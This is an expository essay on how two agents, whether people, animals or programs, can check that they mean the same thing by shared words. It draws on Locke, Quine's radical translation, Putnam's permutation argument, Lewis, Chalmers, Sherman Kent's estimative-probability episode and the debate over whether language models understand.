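# Checking Whether Communicating Agents Mean the Same Thing by Shared Symbols

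## The problem of checking shared meaning through one channel

Two agents can use the same words in the same sentences and still mean different things by them. An agent is anything that sends and receives symbols and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Each agent has its own interpretation, which maps symbols to things, concepts, actions or experiences, and neither agent can observe the other's. They can only send each other more symbols through the channel, the route by which one agent's signals reach the other. The problem of checking shared meaning is how either agent could find out, under these conditions, whether the two interpretations match.

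The English philosopher John Locke, in *Selections from An Essay concerning Human Understanding, Book 3* (1690), described thoughts as "invisible and hidden from others" and remarked that speakers "stand not usually to examine" whether their hearers attach the same idea to a word as they do. Speakers assume so, he wrote, because otherwise they would be talking in vain. Talbot Taylor, in *Mutual Misunderstanding*, makes a similar observation about theorists of language, who ask what people understand and how, but assume that they do understand.

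### A lamp and a switch

Suppose two agents are in separate rooms. One, the watcher, sees a lamp that is either red or green. The other, the operator, sets a switch to up, which fits a red lamp, or down, which fits a green one. In each round the watcher sends the operator one of their two shared words, "ba" or "ku". In some versions a chime sounds in both rooms whenever the switch fits the lamp; in others neither agent ever learns whether it did. This is a signalling game, in which a sender sees a state, a receiver acts on the sender's signal, and both gain when the act fits the state. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a version in which the agents are in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward.

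Neither the watcher nor the operator can observe how the other interprets the words they exchange. The watcher knows the words it sent, any words that came back, how the lamp looked, and what it had in mind when it chose a word. The operator knows the words it received, any it sent back, the positions it chose, and its own inner states. Both also hear the chime, if there is one.

A clearer line between the rooms would not help. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures the damage done by noise as equivocation, H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the sent message X that remains once the receiver has the signal Y. If every "ba" arrives as "ba" and every "ku" as "ku", the equivocation is zero, whether the operator takes "ba" to mean red or green. Abbaschian (2026) points out in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*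 that Shannon's theory assumes known, fixed coding rules, whereas people's rules are private and can diverge. When they diverge and neither party notices, Abbaschian calls the result an undetected misunderstanding.

### How the check runs in a circle

Two words are too few to ask a question with, so we now assume the pair has a larger vocabulary, with words for colours, blood, grass, stopping and going. The watcher tries to check that both agents mean the same thing by "ba".

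1. It asks the operator what "ba" means, and the operator answers that it is the colour of blood.
2. The answer helps only if the operator means by "colour" and "blood" what the watcher means by them.
3. Whether it does is the same sort of question as the one the watcher began with.
4. So the watcher asks about "colour" and "blood", and gets back more words.

From here the chain of checks can go on forever, return to a word it already contains, or stop at something the watcher accepts without a check. It returns to an earlier word if, for example, the operator explains blood as the ba-coloured liquid in the body. Ancient sceptics argued that every attempt to justify a belief faces the same three options.

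An agent with finite time can't follow an endless chain, but a circle is still useful because it can expose inconsistencies. If the operator has swapped the meanings of "ba" (red) and "ku" (green) but has every other word right, it will deny that ba is the colour of blood, and the watcher will notice. If it has also swapped "blood" with "grass" and "stop" with "go", it will agree that ba is the colour of blood, meaning that green is the colour of grass. The sentence "blood is a liquid" would still reveal the mismatch unless the meaning of "liquid" has changed too, so the reshuffle must extend to more words as the vocabulary grows to remain undetected. A systematic reshuffle of what symbols stand for is called a permutation, and if it is thorough enough, the conversation will be word for word the same as it would have been without it.

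In practice, people stop the regress at some point. W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher, thought that we do this by taking the words of our mother tongue at face value. Doing the same would give the watcher a starting point, but no information about what the operator means by the shared symbols.

The best-known illustration of this circle is in the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which imagines someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never reaches what any of them means. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. He thought the task would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language and impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even with all of Chinese literature to read. His claim was about meaning, and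 he allowed that a program might do everything its makers wanted with symbols that meant nothing to it.

Harnad asked how the symbols inside a single system could mean anything at all. The watcher's words already mean something to the watcher, which wonders only whether the operator's meanings match. Its position is closer to that of a second-language learner or a cryptologist. Harnad argued that cryptologists can succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world, and can use word statistics and guesses about what an ancient culture or an enemy government would be likely to write about. The operator could try the same thing. If it knows that the lamp is red in nine rounds out of ten, and it hears "ba" in nine rounds out of ten, then "ba" probably means red. But it did not learn how often the lamp is red from the words alone, and it is also assuming that the watcher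 reports the lamp's colour.

### Five things "same meaning" can mean

The watcher also has to decide what it is checking for. Philosophers and psychologists have had at least five things in mind when they speak of two agents meaning the same by a word:

- same extension: both apply the word to the same things;
- same inferential role: both draw the same conclusions from and to sentences containing it;
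- same reference: it stands for the same thing or kind for both;
- same role in guiding action: it makes the same difference to what both do;
- same experience: it goes with the same kind of experience in both.

Two agents can agree on a word's extension but differ on what it refers to. Suppose the lamp has a red bulb above a green one. The watcher uses "ba" for the colour red. The operator, who saw the lamp once before going to its own room, uses "ba" for the upper bulb. So far the word has applied to the same rounds for both agents, so its observed extension is the same, but it refers to a colour for the watcher and a position for the operator. Swapping the bulbs would reveal the difference.

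Now suppose both agents use "ba" for red, but the operator believes that the lamp turns red when a boiler overheats, and the watcher believes that it turns red when the boiler is ready. The extension and reference of "ba" match, but its inferential roles differ, since the operator concludes from it that there is danger and the watcher concludes that all is well. Locke describes a similar case, in which a child who has noticed only the shining yellow of gold also uses "gold" for the same colour in a peacock's tail. A second speaker adds great weight to the idea, a third adds fusibility to those two properties, and a fourth adds malleability to all three. The child's word differs in extension from everyone else's. The last two speakers' words may have the same extension, if every heavy yellow body that melts can also be hammered flat, and then the speakers differ only in what they would conclude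 on hearing that something is gold.

Agents' actions can match even when hardly anything else does. Suppose the operator takes "ba" to mean green and also wrongly believes that up is the correct switch position for a green lamp. The two mistakes cancel out, so the switch goes up on every "ba", the chime sounds, and nobody has a reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Kondylidis and colleagues found simulated agents that coordinated perfectly while interpreting their signals differently. Philosophers have also long asked whether red might look to one person the way green looks to another. If the watcher's and the operator's experiences differed in that way, every word and every movement of the switch could still be the same.

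Differences like these can also arise outside toy cases. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent counts any concern as high-risk and the second counts only severe ones, but both believe they are enforcing the same policy. Both would presumably agree that high-risk cases should be flagged, so asking them what follows from "high-risk" would not reveal this difference, but asking them to sort actual cases might.

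### Whether the contents have to match at all

*Communication in the Face of Mismatch* (Simpson 2024) describes what it calls the received view, that communication succeeds when the hearer entertains the same content the speaker expressed. Simpson and a number of other philosophers reject this view because people evidently communicate even when the two contents differ. When Asifa Majid asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body, half of them coloured the hand as well and half left it blank. A speaker from one group can still tell a speaker from the other about an arm that spent two weeks in a cast, and get a sensible reply. The hearer may wrongly picture the hand free of plaster, but that will seldom matter.

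In some cases the speaker and hearer cannot share identical content. A woman who says "I am a philosopher" expresses a belief about herself as herself. Her hearer cannot have that belief; he can only believe of her that she is a philosopher. In Ray Buchanan's example, one friend tells another "Every beer is in the bucket" as they prepare for a party. The speaker has no single exact proposition in mind for the hearer to recover.

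There is less agreement about what should replace identity. Alexander Sandgren proposes that the two beliefs need only be about the same thing. On his theory, one belief is about the same thing as another if it meets at least one condition that the other believer would accept as sufficient. Simpson finds this too lax. Suppose a Spinoza who holds that everything is identical to God tells an ordinary man called Norm that cats are wonderful, and Norm mishears and comes to believe that caps are wonderful. By Spinoza's standard, a belief about anything is about the same thing as his own, so the two beliefs can pass Sandgren's test even though the conversation has obviously failed. Simpson would rather require the beliefs to have similar contents, with the similarity depending on how much the two people's beliefs about what they are discussing overlap, so that communication can succeed to different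 degrees.

This helps the watcher, which now has to show only that the interpretations overlap enough for the work at hand, not that they agree in every respect. But the check is still circular, because measuring the overlap requires knowing what the operator believes, and the operator reports its beliefs in the words being checked. If the meanings of those words were thoroughly permuted, the overlap would still look perfect. Simpson finds a related dilemma in Sandgren's theory. If a belief gets its subject matter from a further belief about it, that further belief needs a subject matter too, so the explanation is either endless or circular. One way out that Simpson offers is to accept the circle, on the holist view that beliefs get their content from one another. That view may well be right about what content is, but it doesn't give one agent a way to find out which content the other has.

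### Proof, good evidence and a bound on error

"Verify" is nearly as ambiguous as "meaning". In its strictest sense, it requires proof that rules out every rival interpretation. The words in the lamp case cannot provide that proof, because reversing red and green throughout the operator's interpretation would leave every message unchanged. Proof is easier if the watcher may assume that the operator means red by one word and green by the other, and that it follows the correct rule for the switch. Those assumptions leave only two possible interpretations of the words, and a single chime after a single "ba" settles which is right.

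Good evidence is a weaker standard, requiring only that the watcher's observations be more probable if the interpretations match than if they do not. Its strength depends on which alternative explanation the watcher is considering. Suppose the chime has sounded ten times running. An operator that shares the watcher's interpretation and knows the rule was certain to produce that record. One that ignored the words and moved the switch at random had a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so the record favours understanding over guesswork by a factor of 1,024. But the operator whose two mistakes cancel was also certain to produce it, so no number of chimes would help the watcher distinguish that operator from one that understands.

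Another approach is to bound how often two agents will disagree, without determining what the other agent means. In the test used by Schoenegger and colleagues, two agents judge whether a word applies to each of a sample of events. The word passes if the Wilson upper bound on their rate of contradiction is no higher than a chosen threshold, and if both agents give definite verdicts often enough for the comparison to count. The agents need not have identical internal representations. If they never contradict each other in k comparisons, the bound is z²/(k + z²), where z is about 1.645 at 95 per cent confidence. A threshold of 5 per cent then requires 52 comparisons without a contradiction, and a threshold of 1 per cent requires 268. The Wilson formula is an approximation, and an exact binomial calculation requires 59 and 299. Either way, the bound holds only for events like those in the sample,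 and only if both agents give their real verdicts, which Schoenegger and colleagues explicitly assume.

### Where the chain of checks could stop

The chain can stop at evidence only if it reaches something besides symbols. Tying symbols to such a thing is called grounding, and there are three main proposals for what that thing might be. Perceptual grounding ties a word to what an agent's senses pick out when the word applies. Causal grounding ties a word to the thing that led, through some history of causes, to the agent's use of it. Pragmatic grounding ties a word to what agents do with it and whether those acts succeed.

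Harnad favoured grounding symbols in perception. An agent learns from experience to pick out horses and, separately, stripes, and the names "horse" and "stripes" rest on those abilities. "Zebra" can then be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who had never seen a zebra could use that description to recognise one. On this account, only a base of elementary words must be tied directly to perception, and something like a dictionary can supply the rest. Two agents would then have to compare only their base words, provided they also combine words in the same way. Harnad conceded that even if a system could identify and describe everything its symbols referred to, this would not guarantee that the symbols had subjective meaning.

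The perceptual proposal requires the operator to come and look at the lamp. The causal proposal requires somebody to trace how the watcher and the operator each acquired "ba". The pragmatic proposal requires only the chime, but both of them have to trust it.

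## Checking by asking: paraphrases and definitions

The easiest check is for one agent to ask the other a question and study the answer. This requires no lamp or chime. Some questions reveal more than others, and the ones below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

### From repeating a message to answering test questions

The watcher can ask the operator to repeat a message. If "ba" went out and "ku" comes back, something went wrong on the line or in the operator's memory. A correct repetition shows that the signal arrived, but a tape recorder could also repeat the message without understanding it.

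Paraphrasing demands more than repeating, because the operator has to pick different words. William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People were arguing over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Both sides could repeat the question perfectly. If asked to paraphrase "go round", one side might say it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, and the other that it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The man does the first but not the second, so the two sides disagree only about what "go round" means. Paraphrasing it as "circle" would not have revealed this, because both sides could accept that word.

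A definition covers every sentence that contains the word, but people use many words they can't define. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers points to the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists against Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. The two may agree about the whale's lungs and warm blood without either having a clear definition of "fish". People are also sometimes wrong about what their own words mean. Chalmers imagines someone who thinks "lie" covers any false statement, so he says Sue lied even though he agrees she didn't believe her statement was false. After reflection he takes back the claim. If asked earlier for a definition, he would have given one he soon rejected.

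Test questions get closer to how an agent uses a word. "If the lamp is ba, is the boiler in danger?" would reveal the two agents' different beliefs about the boiler. But a surprising answer doesn't always come from a difference in meaning. In psychology experiments, most university-educated subjects deny that "boats have wheels" follows from "all vehicles have wheels" and "boats are vehicles", though they accept the same argument about bikes. An examiner might decide that they mean something odd by "all" or "follows". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) reports that the boat version also raises subjects' skin conductance, slows them down and lowers their confidence. The psychologist Wim De Neys concluded that they do recognise the logical rule, but usually not strongly enough to accept a plainly false conclusion.

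### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers recommends a stronger procedure, the method of elimination, for testing whether two people who disagree over a sentence disagree about the world or only about a word.

1. They stop using the suspect word.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose settlement either way would lead them, if they were reasonable, to agree on the original sentence too.
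3. If they find one, and the disagreement over it is not itself verbal, there was something of substance in the dispute. If they find none, it was probably verbal.

Two people may disagree over whether free will is compatible with determinism. If they stop using the words "free will", they may find that they still disagree over whether determinism leaves room for moral responsibility, or that they agree about how much responsibility it leaves and differ only over how much "free will" requires. When the dispute is over what something is, Chalmers splits the word in two. Here, freedom₁ is the ability to do what one wants, and freedom₂ is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If the two people agree about what each of these is worth and what depends on it, they have little left to dispute except which one should be called "freedom".

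The method starts from a disagreement, but the watcher and the operator may have agreed all along. Chalmers notes that agreement can be merely verbal too, when people accept the same sentence because they understand a key term differently. The natural way to adapt the method is to ban the word the watcher and the operator agree on and check whether they still agree.

Sometimes a language has no other words for stating a dispute. If its only predicate were "tall", nobody who gave up that word could state any dispute about height. Chalmers thinks this seldom happens in English. If two people agree on every fact about an object that they can state without "car" or its cognates, any remaining argument over whether it is a car is only verbal. He thinks "ought", "conscious" and "exist" are exceptions, and calls the concepts they express bedrock. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's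 brain and behaviour and still disagree over whether the mouse is conscious, and the available substitutes ("it has experiences", "there is something it is like to be a mouse") only restate the question.

Not everyone accepts that bedrock concepts exist. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, further questions about its consciousness are empty. Others may see only a web of related words with no privileged stopping point, and Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument against them. He also assumes that both sides of a bedrock dispute have the same concept and hold different opinions. Agents checking meanings could not use elimination to confirm this, because two agents with different concepts behind the word "ought" would also end up with nothing further to say.

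Chalmers doesn't offer the method as a mechanical procedure. If the second step turns up a sentence containing another suspect word, the two people ban that word too and continue, hoping to reach common ground. At every stage they rely on the words they haven't yet banned.

### The analysts who agreed on "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate described an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year as a "serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and the Board of National Estimates and then a committee of the intelligence agencies had approved the wording. Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack.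 The chairman was taken aback, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent asked the other Board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 in favor of an attack and the highest was 80 to 20, though the members had all approved the same sentence. This bothered Kent and his colleague Max Foster more than the misunderstanding with the State Department did. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and Kent wondered whether the Board had only seemed to agree over that time.

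Repetition could not have exposed this, and a paraphrase probably could not have either, since a member at either end could have accepted "there is a real danger of attack". Kent asked his colleagues to restate the judgement in numbers, without the phrase, much as Chalmers later recommended.

Kent's figures show that the Board members had no common forecast, but they do not by themselves show that the members understood "serious possibility" differently. If every member had taken the phrase to mean, for example, anything above one chance in six, they could all have approved it and still differed this widely about the Yugoslav danger. Checking whether they shared an understanding of the phrase would have required asking each member what range of odds it could cover. The chairman's case is clearer evidence of a difference in understanding, because he was trying to infer a forecast from the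 phrase and arrived at a much lower one than Kent's.

Kent and Foster drew up a table that assigned words to numerical odds. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30 per cent, give or take about 10. Analysts were to use "possible" when they could give no odds, and never with a modifier such as "serious". Some colleagues laughed at the scheme, and one called it bogus precision. Some words needed defining more than others. David Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

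Kent could learn something from the answers only because he assumed the rest of the language was shared, including the numbers. He didn't ask what anyone meant by "80 to 20", though he might have had reason to. Bookmakers usually quote the odds against a horse, so a Board member used to betting on races could have said "80 to 20" to mean a one-in-five chance. Asking whether an attack was more likely than heads on a coin toss would have settled that, provided both men understood "more likely" and "heads". Nobody on the Board seriously doubted that they did. They had all learned to count and seen coins tossed, and that common background made the numbers worth trusting.

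### Three animals and a shuffle

An agent that could not assume that any meanings were shared would be much worse off. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that two interpretations can differ on what almost every word refers to and still make exactly the same sentences true.

Suppose the watcher and the operator talk only about a dog, a cat and a parrot. They have three names, "Rex", "Tom" and "Polly", and two predicates, "is furry" and "is bigger than". The watcher uses all five in the ordinary way. To get the operator's interpretation, we replace the dog with the cat, the cat with the parrot and the parrot with the dog, and then reinterpret every name and predicate to match.

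| Symbol | Watcher's interpretation | Operator's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the parrot |
| "Polly" | the parrot | the dog |
| "is furry" | true of dog and cat | true of cat and parrot |
| "is bigger than" | holds of dog–cat, dog–parrot, cat–parrot | holds of cat–parrot, cat–dog, parrot–dog |

Now check the sentences one at a time.

| Sentence | Watcher | Operator | Both |
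|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is furry | dog, on the list | cat, on the list | true |
| Tom is furry | cat, on the list | parrot, on the list | true |
| Polly is furry | parrot, not on the list | dog, not on the list | false |
| Rex is bigger than Tom | dog–cat, listed | cat–parrot, listed | true |
| Rex is bigger than Polly | dog–parrot, listed | cat–dog, listed | true |
| Tom is bigger than Polly | cat–parrot, listed | parrot–dog, listed | true |

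Reversing any of the last three sentences makes it false for both agents, and so does comparing an animal with itself. Longer sentences also have the same truth value for both agents. "Everything furry is bigger than Polly" is true for the watcher because the dog and the cat are both bigger than the parrot. It is true for the operator because cat–dog and parrot–dog are both on its list.

This holds for any number of objects. If π is the shuffle, a name that stands for x in the watcher's interpretation stands for π(x) in the operator's, and the operator's version of a predicate is true of π(x) exactly when the watcher's is true of x. The simplest sentences therefore keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs because π neither loses nor adds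 an object.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives an example of how a partial shuffle could arise by accident. A four-year-old watching three sprinters mixes up their names and thinks "is Jamaican" applies to whoever is in the outside or middle lane. With the runners in their current lanes, she happens to agree with an adult about which names go with "is Jamaican". One more question, about whether Bolt will still be Jamaican after he changes lanes, might well reveal her misunderstanding.

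Even asking what would be true in other circumstances doesn't reveal a complete shuffle. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe Putnam's example of two invented words, "cat*" and "mat*". In any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat*" applies to cherries and "mat*" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats. Otherwise both apply to quarks. "A cat* is on a mat*" is then true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat. Someone who had always used "cat" to mean "cat*" and "mat" to mean "mat*" would be referring to cherries and trees in worlds like ours, but would still give the ordinary answer about whether "a cat is on a mat" in every imaginable situation.

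Quine had reached a similar result with what he called proxy functions. A proxy function pairs every object with exactly one other object, its proxy. We then reinterpret each predicate so that it is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. The shuffle of the animals is a small proxy function. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of a thing is the rest of the universe. The name "Rex" then stands for the universe minus the dog, and "is furry" is true of the universe minus any one furry animal.

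Abbott and Hauser observe that Quine accepted this indeterminacy of reference, while Putnam found it intolerable and blamed metaphysical realism. Metaphysical realism holds that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks, so even a theory that passed every test could be false. Putnam later changed his mind about the argument against realism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. The shuffle is a logical result and holds whether or not that argument succeeds.

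### Whether anyone could mean the shuffled things

Presumably nobody means "the rest of the universe" by a dog's name, and David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) proposes a reason. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, and only the minority that follow real similarities in nature are eligible to be meant. Eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things make a better class than metal things, which make a better class than green things, and all three are far better than a random assortment. On this view, the right interpretation of a language makes as much of what its speakers believe true as possible, while keeping the meanings of their words as eligible as possible. The operator's "furry" would then apply to the dog and the cat, which share fur, rather than to the cat and the parrot, which have no comparable likeness that the dog lacks.

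If Lewis is right, the permutation argument is much weaker against the watcher. Two agents who live in the same world and would use every word in the same way will also mean the same things, because use and eligibility together determine meaning. His proposal is also strongest against the permutations that questions are least able to detect. An operator that has swapped only "red" and "green" has given both words natural meanings, but a question about blood will expose the swap. A permutation large enough to get past every question will usually give many words unnatural classes, which Lewis's rule counts against.

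The exceptions are symmetrical cases. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and exchanging them throughout algebra leaves every theorem true. If two mathematicians had attached "i" to different roots, neither meaning would be more natural, and they would agree on every theorem. A more practical worry is that the watcher cannot independently verify that Lewis is right. Lewis reasoned that Putnam's conclusion is incredible, so something must constrain reference, and he was inclined to favour eligibility as the constraint.

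Other philosophers would say that "Rex" stands for the dog because the dog is at the start of the causal history that led to the operator's use of the name. Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose the watcher asks whether the animal that the operator calls "Rex" caused the operator to use the name, and the operator agrees. The shuffle reinterprets "caused" along with the other predicates, so in the operator's language it stands for a relation that holds between the cat and the name, and the answer is true again.

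Lewis thought this reply confused conforming to a causal constraint with making the sentence "reference depends on causes" come out true. If such a constraint exists, the right interpretation has to conform to it, and making the sentence true is not enough. He also saw that Putnam's side seems to win every exchange because a challenger can always ask how the words of the latest answer got their reference, so the respondent loses the argument even when the answer was correct. That seems a good defence of determinate reference, but it gives little help to the watcher, who receives only the answers. The operator's words may conform to a causal constraint, but the watcher could not find out without examining the causes.

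Michael Dummett and Quine would have doubted that there was anything further to find. Dummett held that the meaning of a statement consists in its use, much as the powers of a chess piece consist in its role in the game, so two people who agree completely about a statement's use agree about its meaning. Quine wrote that there is nothing in linguistic meaning that overt behaviour cannot reveal. Critics such as Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor regard understanding as a state of mind that behaviour may only partly reveal. When nothing anyone could do would reveal a difference, as with the two mathematicians, Dummett and Quine have the stronger case, since it is hard to see what either mathematician would be missing.

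Even on their view, asking isn't sufficient, because use includes much more than answering questions. If the watcher says "Please bring me Rex" and the operator brings the cat, their uses of "Rex" differ, and by Dummett's standard so do their meanings. Pointing at the dog and asking its name might also have revealed the difference, but no series of questions and answers about fur and size would have.

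### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described an agent that has encountered a language only in other people's messages. Two English speakers are stranded on separate desert islands and write to each other through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus listens in on the cable until it can predict how each of them tends to reply, and one day it starts answering in place of one of them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recounts an example in which an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. They had large language models in mind, and concluded that no system trained on linguistic form alone can learn meaning.

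The remaining islander faces an extreme form of the problem with checking by asking. The octopus has studied the same kind of evidence that questions produce, so one would expect it to give a good paraphrase or definition whether or not it understands.

A common reply is that the octopus has already learned a good deal of meaning. It can work out that coconuts are hard, grow on trees and would hurt someone if they fell on them, so it knows much of the inferential role of "coconut". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one holds. If meaning is reference, a system trained only on text lacks it. But Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. If sense counts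 as a kind of meaning, the paper argues, a language model's internal representations can carry it.

This is a fair answer to the claim that text contains no meaning at all. It does not answer the watcher's question about reference, because a permutation does not change inferential role. The operator who calls the cat "Rex" draws the same conclusions from "Rex is furry" as the watcher. Asking questions can therefore give good evidence that two agents share a word's inferential role without settling what the word stands for.

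Recent writers have not settled the dispute over the octopus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field deeply divided on whether such models understand what they read and write. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) and *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) take opposite sides, as their titles suggest. Bender and colleagues use "stochastic parrots" to describe systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* offers evidence against that description from tasks that resemble invented languages.

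*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another reply to Bender and Koller, in which some writers look for reference in correspondences between how a model organises its words and how the world is organised. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports that researchers can map these lists onto those that vision models produce for images, accurately enough to pick out the right visual concept from the text side alone. Similarly, an octopus that had never seen a coconut might still have placed "coconut" correctly among its other words.

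Lewis credits the mathematician Max Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument in 1928. Newman objected to relying on structure because, if any relations at all will do, a pattern of relations can be found in any collection with enough members. A correspondence is therefore informative only if we restrict it to relations that matter, such as visual similarity, and that restriction is close to Lewis's idea of eligibility. The match between text and images looks like good evidence of this restricted kind, but the researchers who found it could inspect the insides of both systems, which an islander with only a cable cannot do.

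## Checking against objects and events both agents can observe

If an islander could hold up a coconut and ask the octopus what it was, the answer would depend on the coconut as well as on words, so the islander would learn something they could not learn from any letter.

### A linguist with no interpreter

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how far such a check could go between two people with no words in common. He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied, without an interpreter, and called this task radical translation. When a rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

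The linguist can't simply wait for the speaker to say more. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker will usually volunteer only one at a time. When he says the word for rabbit, he doesn't say the word for animal, so the two words will seem to apply to different things. To find out whether he would accept "Animal" for every rabbit, the linguist has to say the words himself, as questions, in the presence of various things.

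To do that, the linguist must be able to recognise yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide, and Quine remarked that the Turks' are nearly the reverse of ours. Suppose the speaker usually answers either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him and note which answer he gets, since people mostly agree with what they have just said. He can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word and see which leaves the speaker calmer. Neither test is conclusive, but if his later translations go badly, the linguist can switch the meanings he assigned to the two words.

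This improves on asking for definitions because the linguist's first guess doesn't depend on any shared words. He then keeps or drops the guess based on his later successes and failures. He does assume that the man seldom contradicts himself and prefers agreement to contradiction, but these assumptions are about people, not vocabulary.

Once the linguist has identified the man's words for yes and no, he asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records the answers to discover what Quine called the sentence's stimulus meaning. This has an affirmative part, the stimulations that would prompt the man to assent, and a negative part, those that would prompt him to dissent. Quine required a change of verdict because the man may assent for reasons unrelated to the current stimulation. If he knows that a friend is out tracking a giraffe, for example, he will assent all day to a sentence reporting it,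 whatever the linguist shows him. A stimulation s therefore belongs to the affirmative part if there is another stimulation s′ such that the man would dissent when asked after s′, and would then assent when asked again after s. The negative part is defined the same way, with assent and dissent swapped.

Quine used "stimulation" to mean a pattern of light reaching the eye over some limited time, ideally with a blindfold before and after, together with whatever reaches the other senses. He distinguished this from the rabbit itself, because a good enough fake would prompt the same assent and a real rabbit in bad light might not.

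The comparison can suggest a difference in meaning where there is none. Quine imagined a local fly that appears only near rabbits. The man sees the fly in the grass and assents to "Gavagai?" before any rabbit is visible, while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Their stimulus meanings differ, but most of us would say that the man knows more about flies, not that he means something else. The method also works badly for sentences that depend little on current events. A claim about ancestors or the law has almost no stimulus meaning, because few sights or sounds would change anyone's verdict on it.

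### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Quine argued that even if the man assents to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?", the linguist still cannot tell what "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or rabbithood in the abstract. Wherever one of these is present the others are too, so the man would give the same answers whichever he meant.

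Pointing can distinguish a dog from a cat because the two can be in different places. It can't distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts or its present stage, since all of these occupy the same place and anyone who points at one points at all of them.

The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the word means a rabbit part, the answer should be no. But he has to translate "the same as" into the man's language, and he may have mistranslated that phrase too. The table gives the answers to expect under three translations.

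| "Gavagai" | The phrase he takes for "the same as" | Ear and foot of one rabbit | One rabbit at dawn and at dusk | Two rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | yes | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit part | belongs to the same animal as | yes | yes | no |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | yes | yes | no |

Asking whether there are one or two gavagais has the same problem, because the linguist can adjust his translation of the number words to fit. Quine thought that the translations of articles, plurals, pronouns and "same" all depend on one another. He also thought that a linguist who chooses "rabbit" assumes the man is enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for their stages.

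Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The philosopher Raatikainen observes in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* that no reply to this thesis has won wide acceptance. The thesis is less of a problem for an observer than it sounds, because if one hunter means rabbits and another means undetached rabbit parts, they will still shout at the same moments and catch the same animals. The linguist's method detects differences in the situations that call for a sentence, and these are the differences most likely to cause trouble.

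### Giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt

The linguist knows neither what the man's words mean nor what he believes. If the man says "Gavagai" at a clump of grass, the word may not mean "rabbit", or he may have thought he saw one. Quine advised that when someone seems to assert something startlingly false, a hidden difference of language is the more likely explanation. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

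Quine applied the principle of charity mainly to logic. A linguist can identify a word for "not" by finding one that turns short sentences a speaker accepts into sentences he rejects, and the reverse. The linguist can identify a word for "and" by finding one that forms compounds the speaker accepts exactly when he accepts both parts. If a translation implies that the speaker sincerely accepts "it is raining and it is not raining", the translator has made a mistake. We treat our neighbours the same way. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we suppose that the question had two senses and that the answer is yes in one and no in the other.

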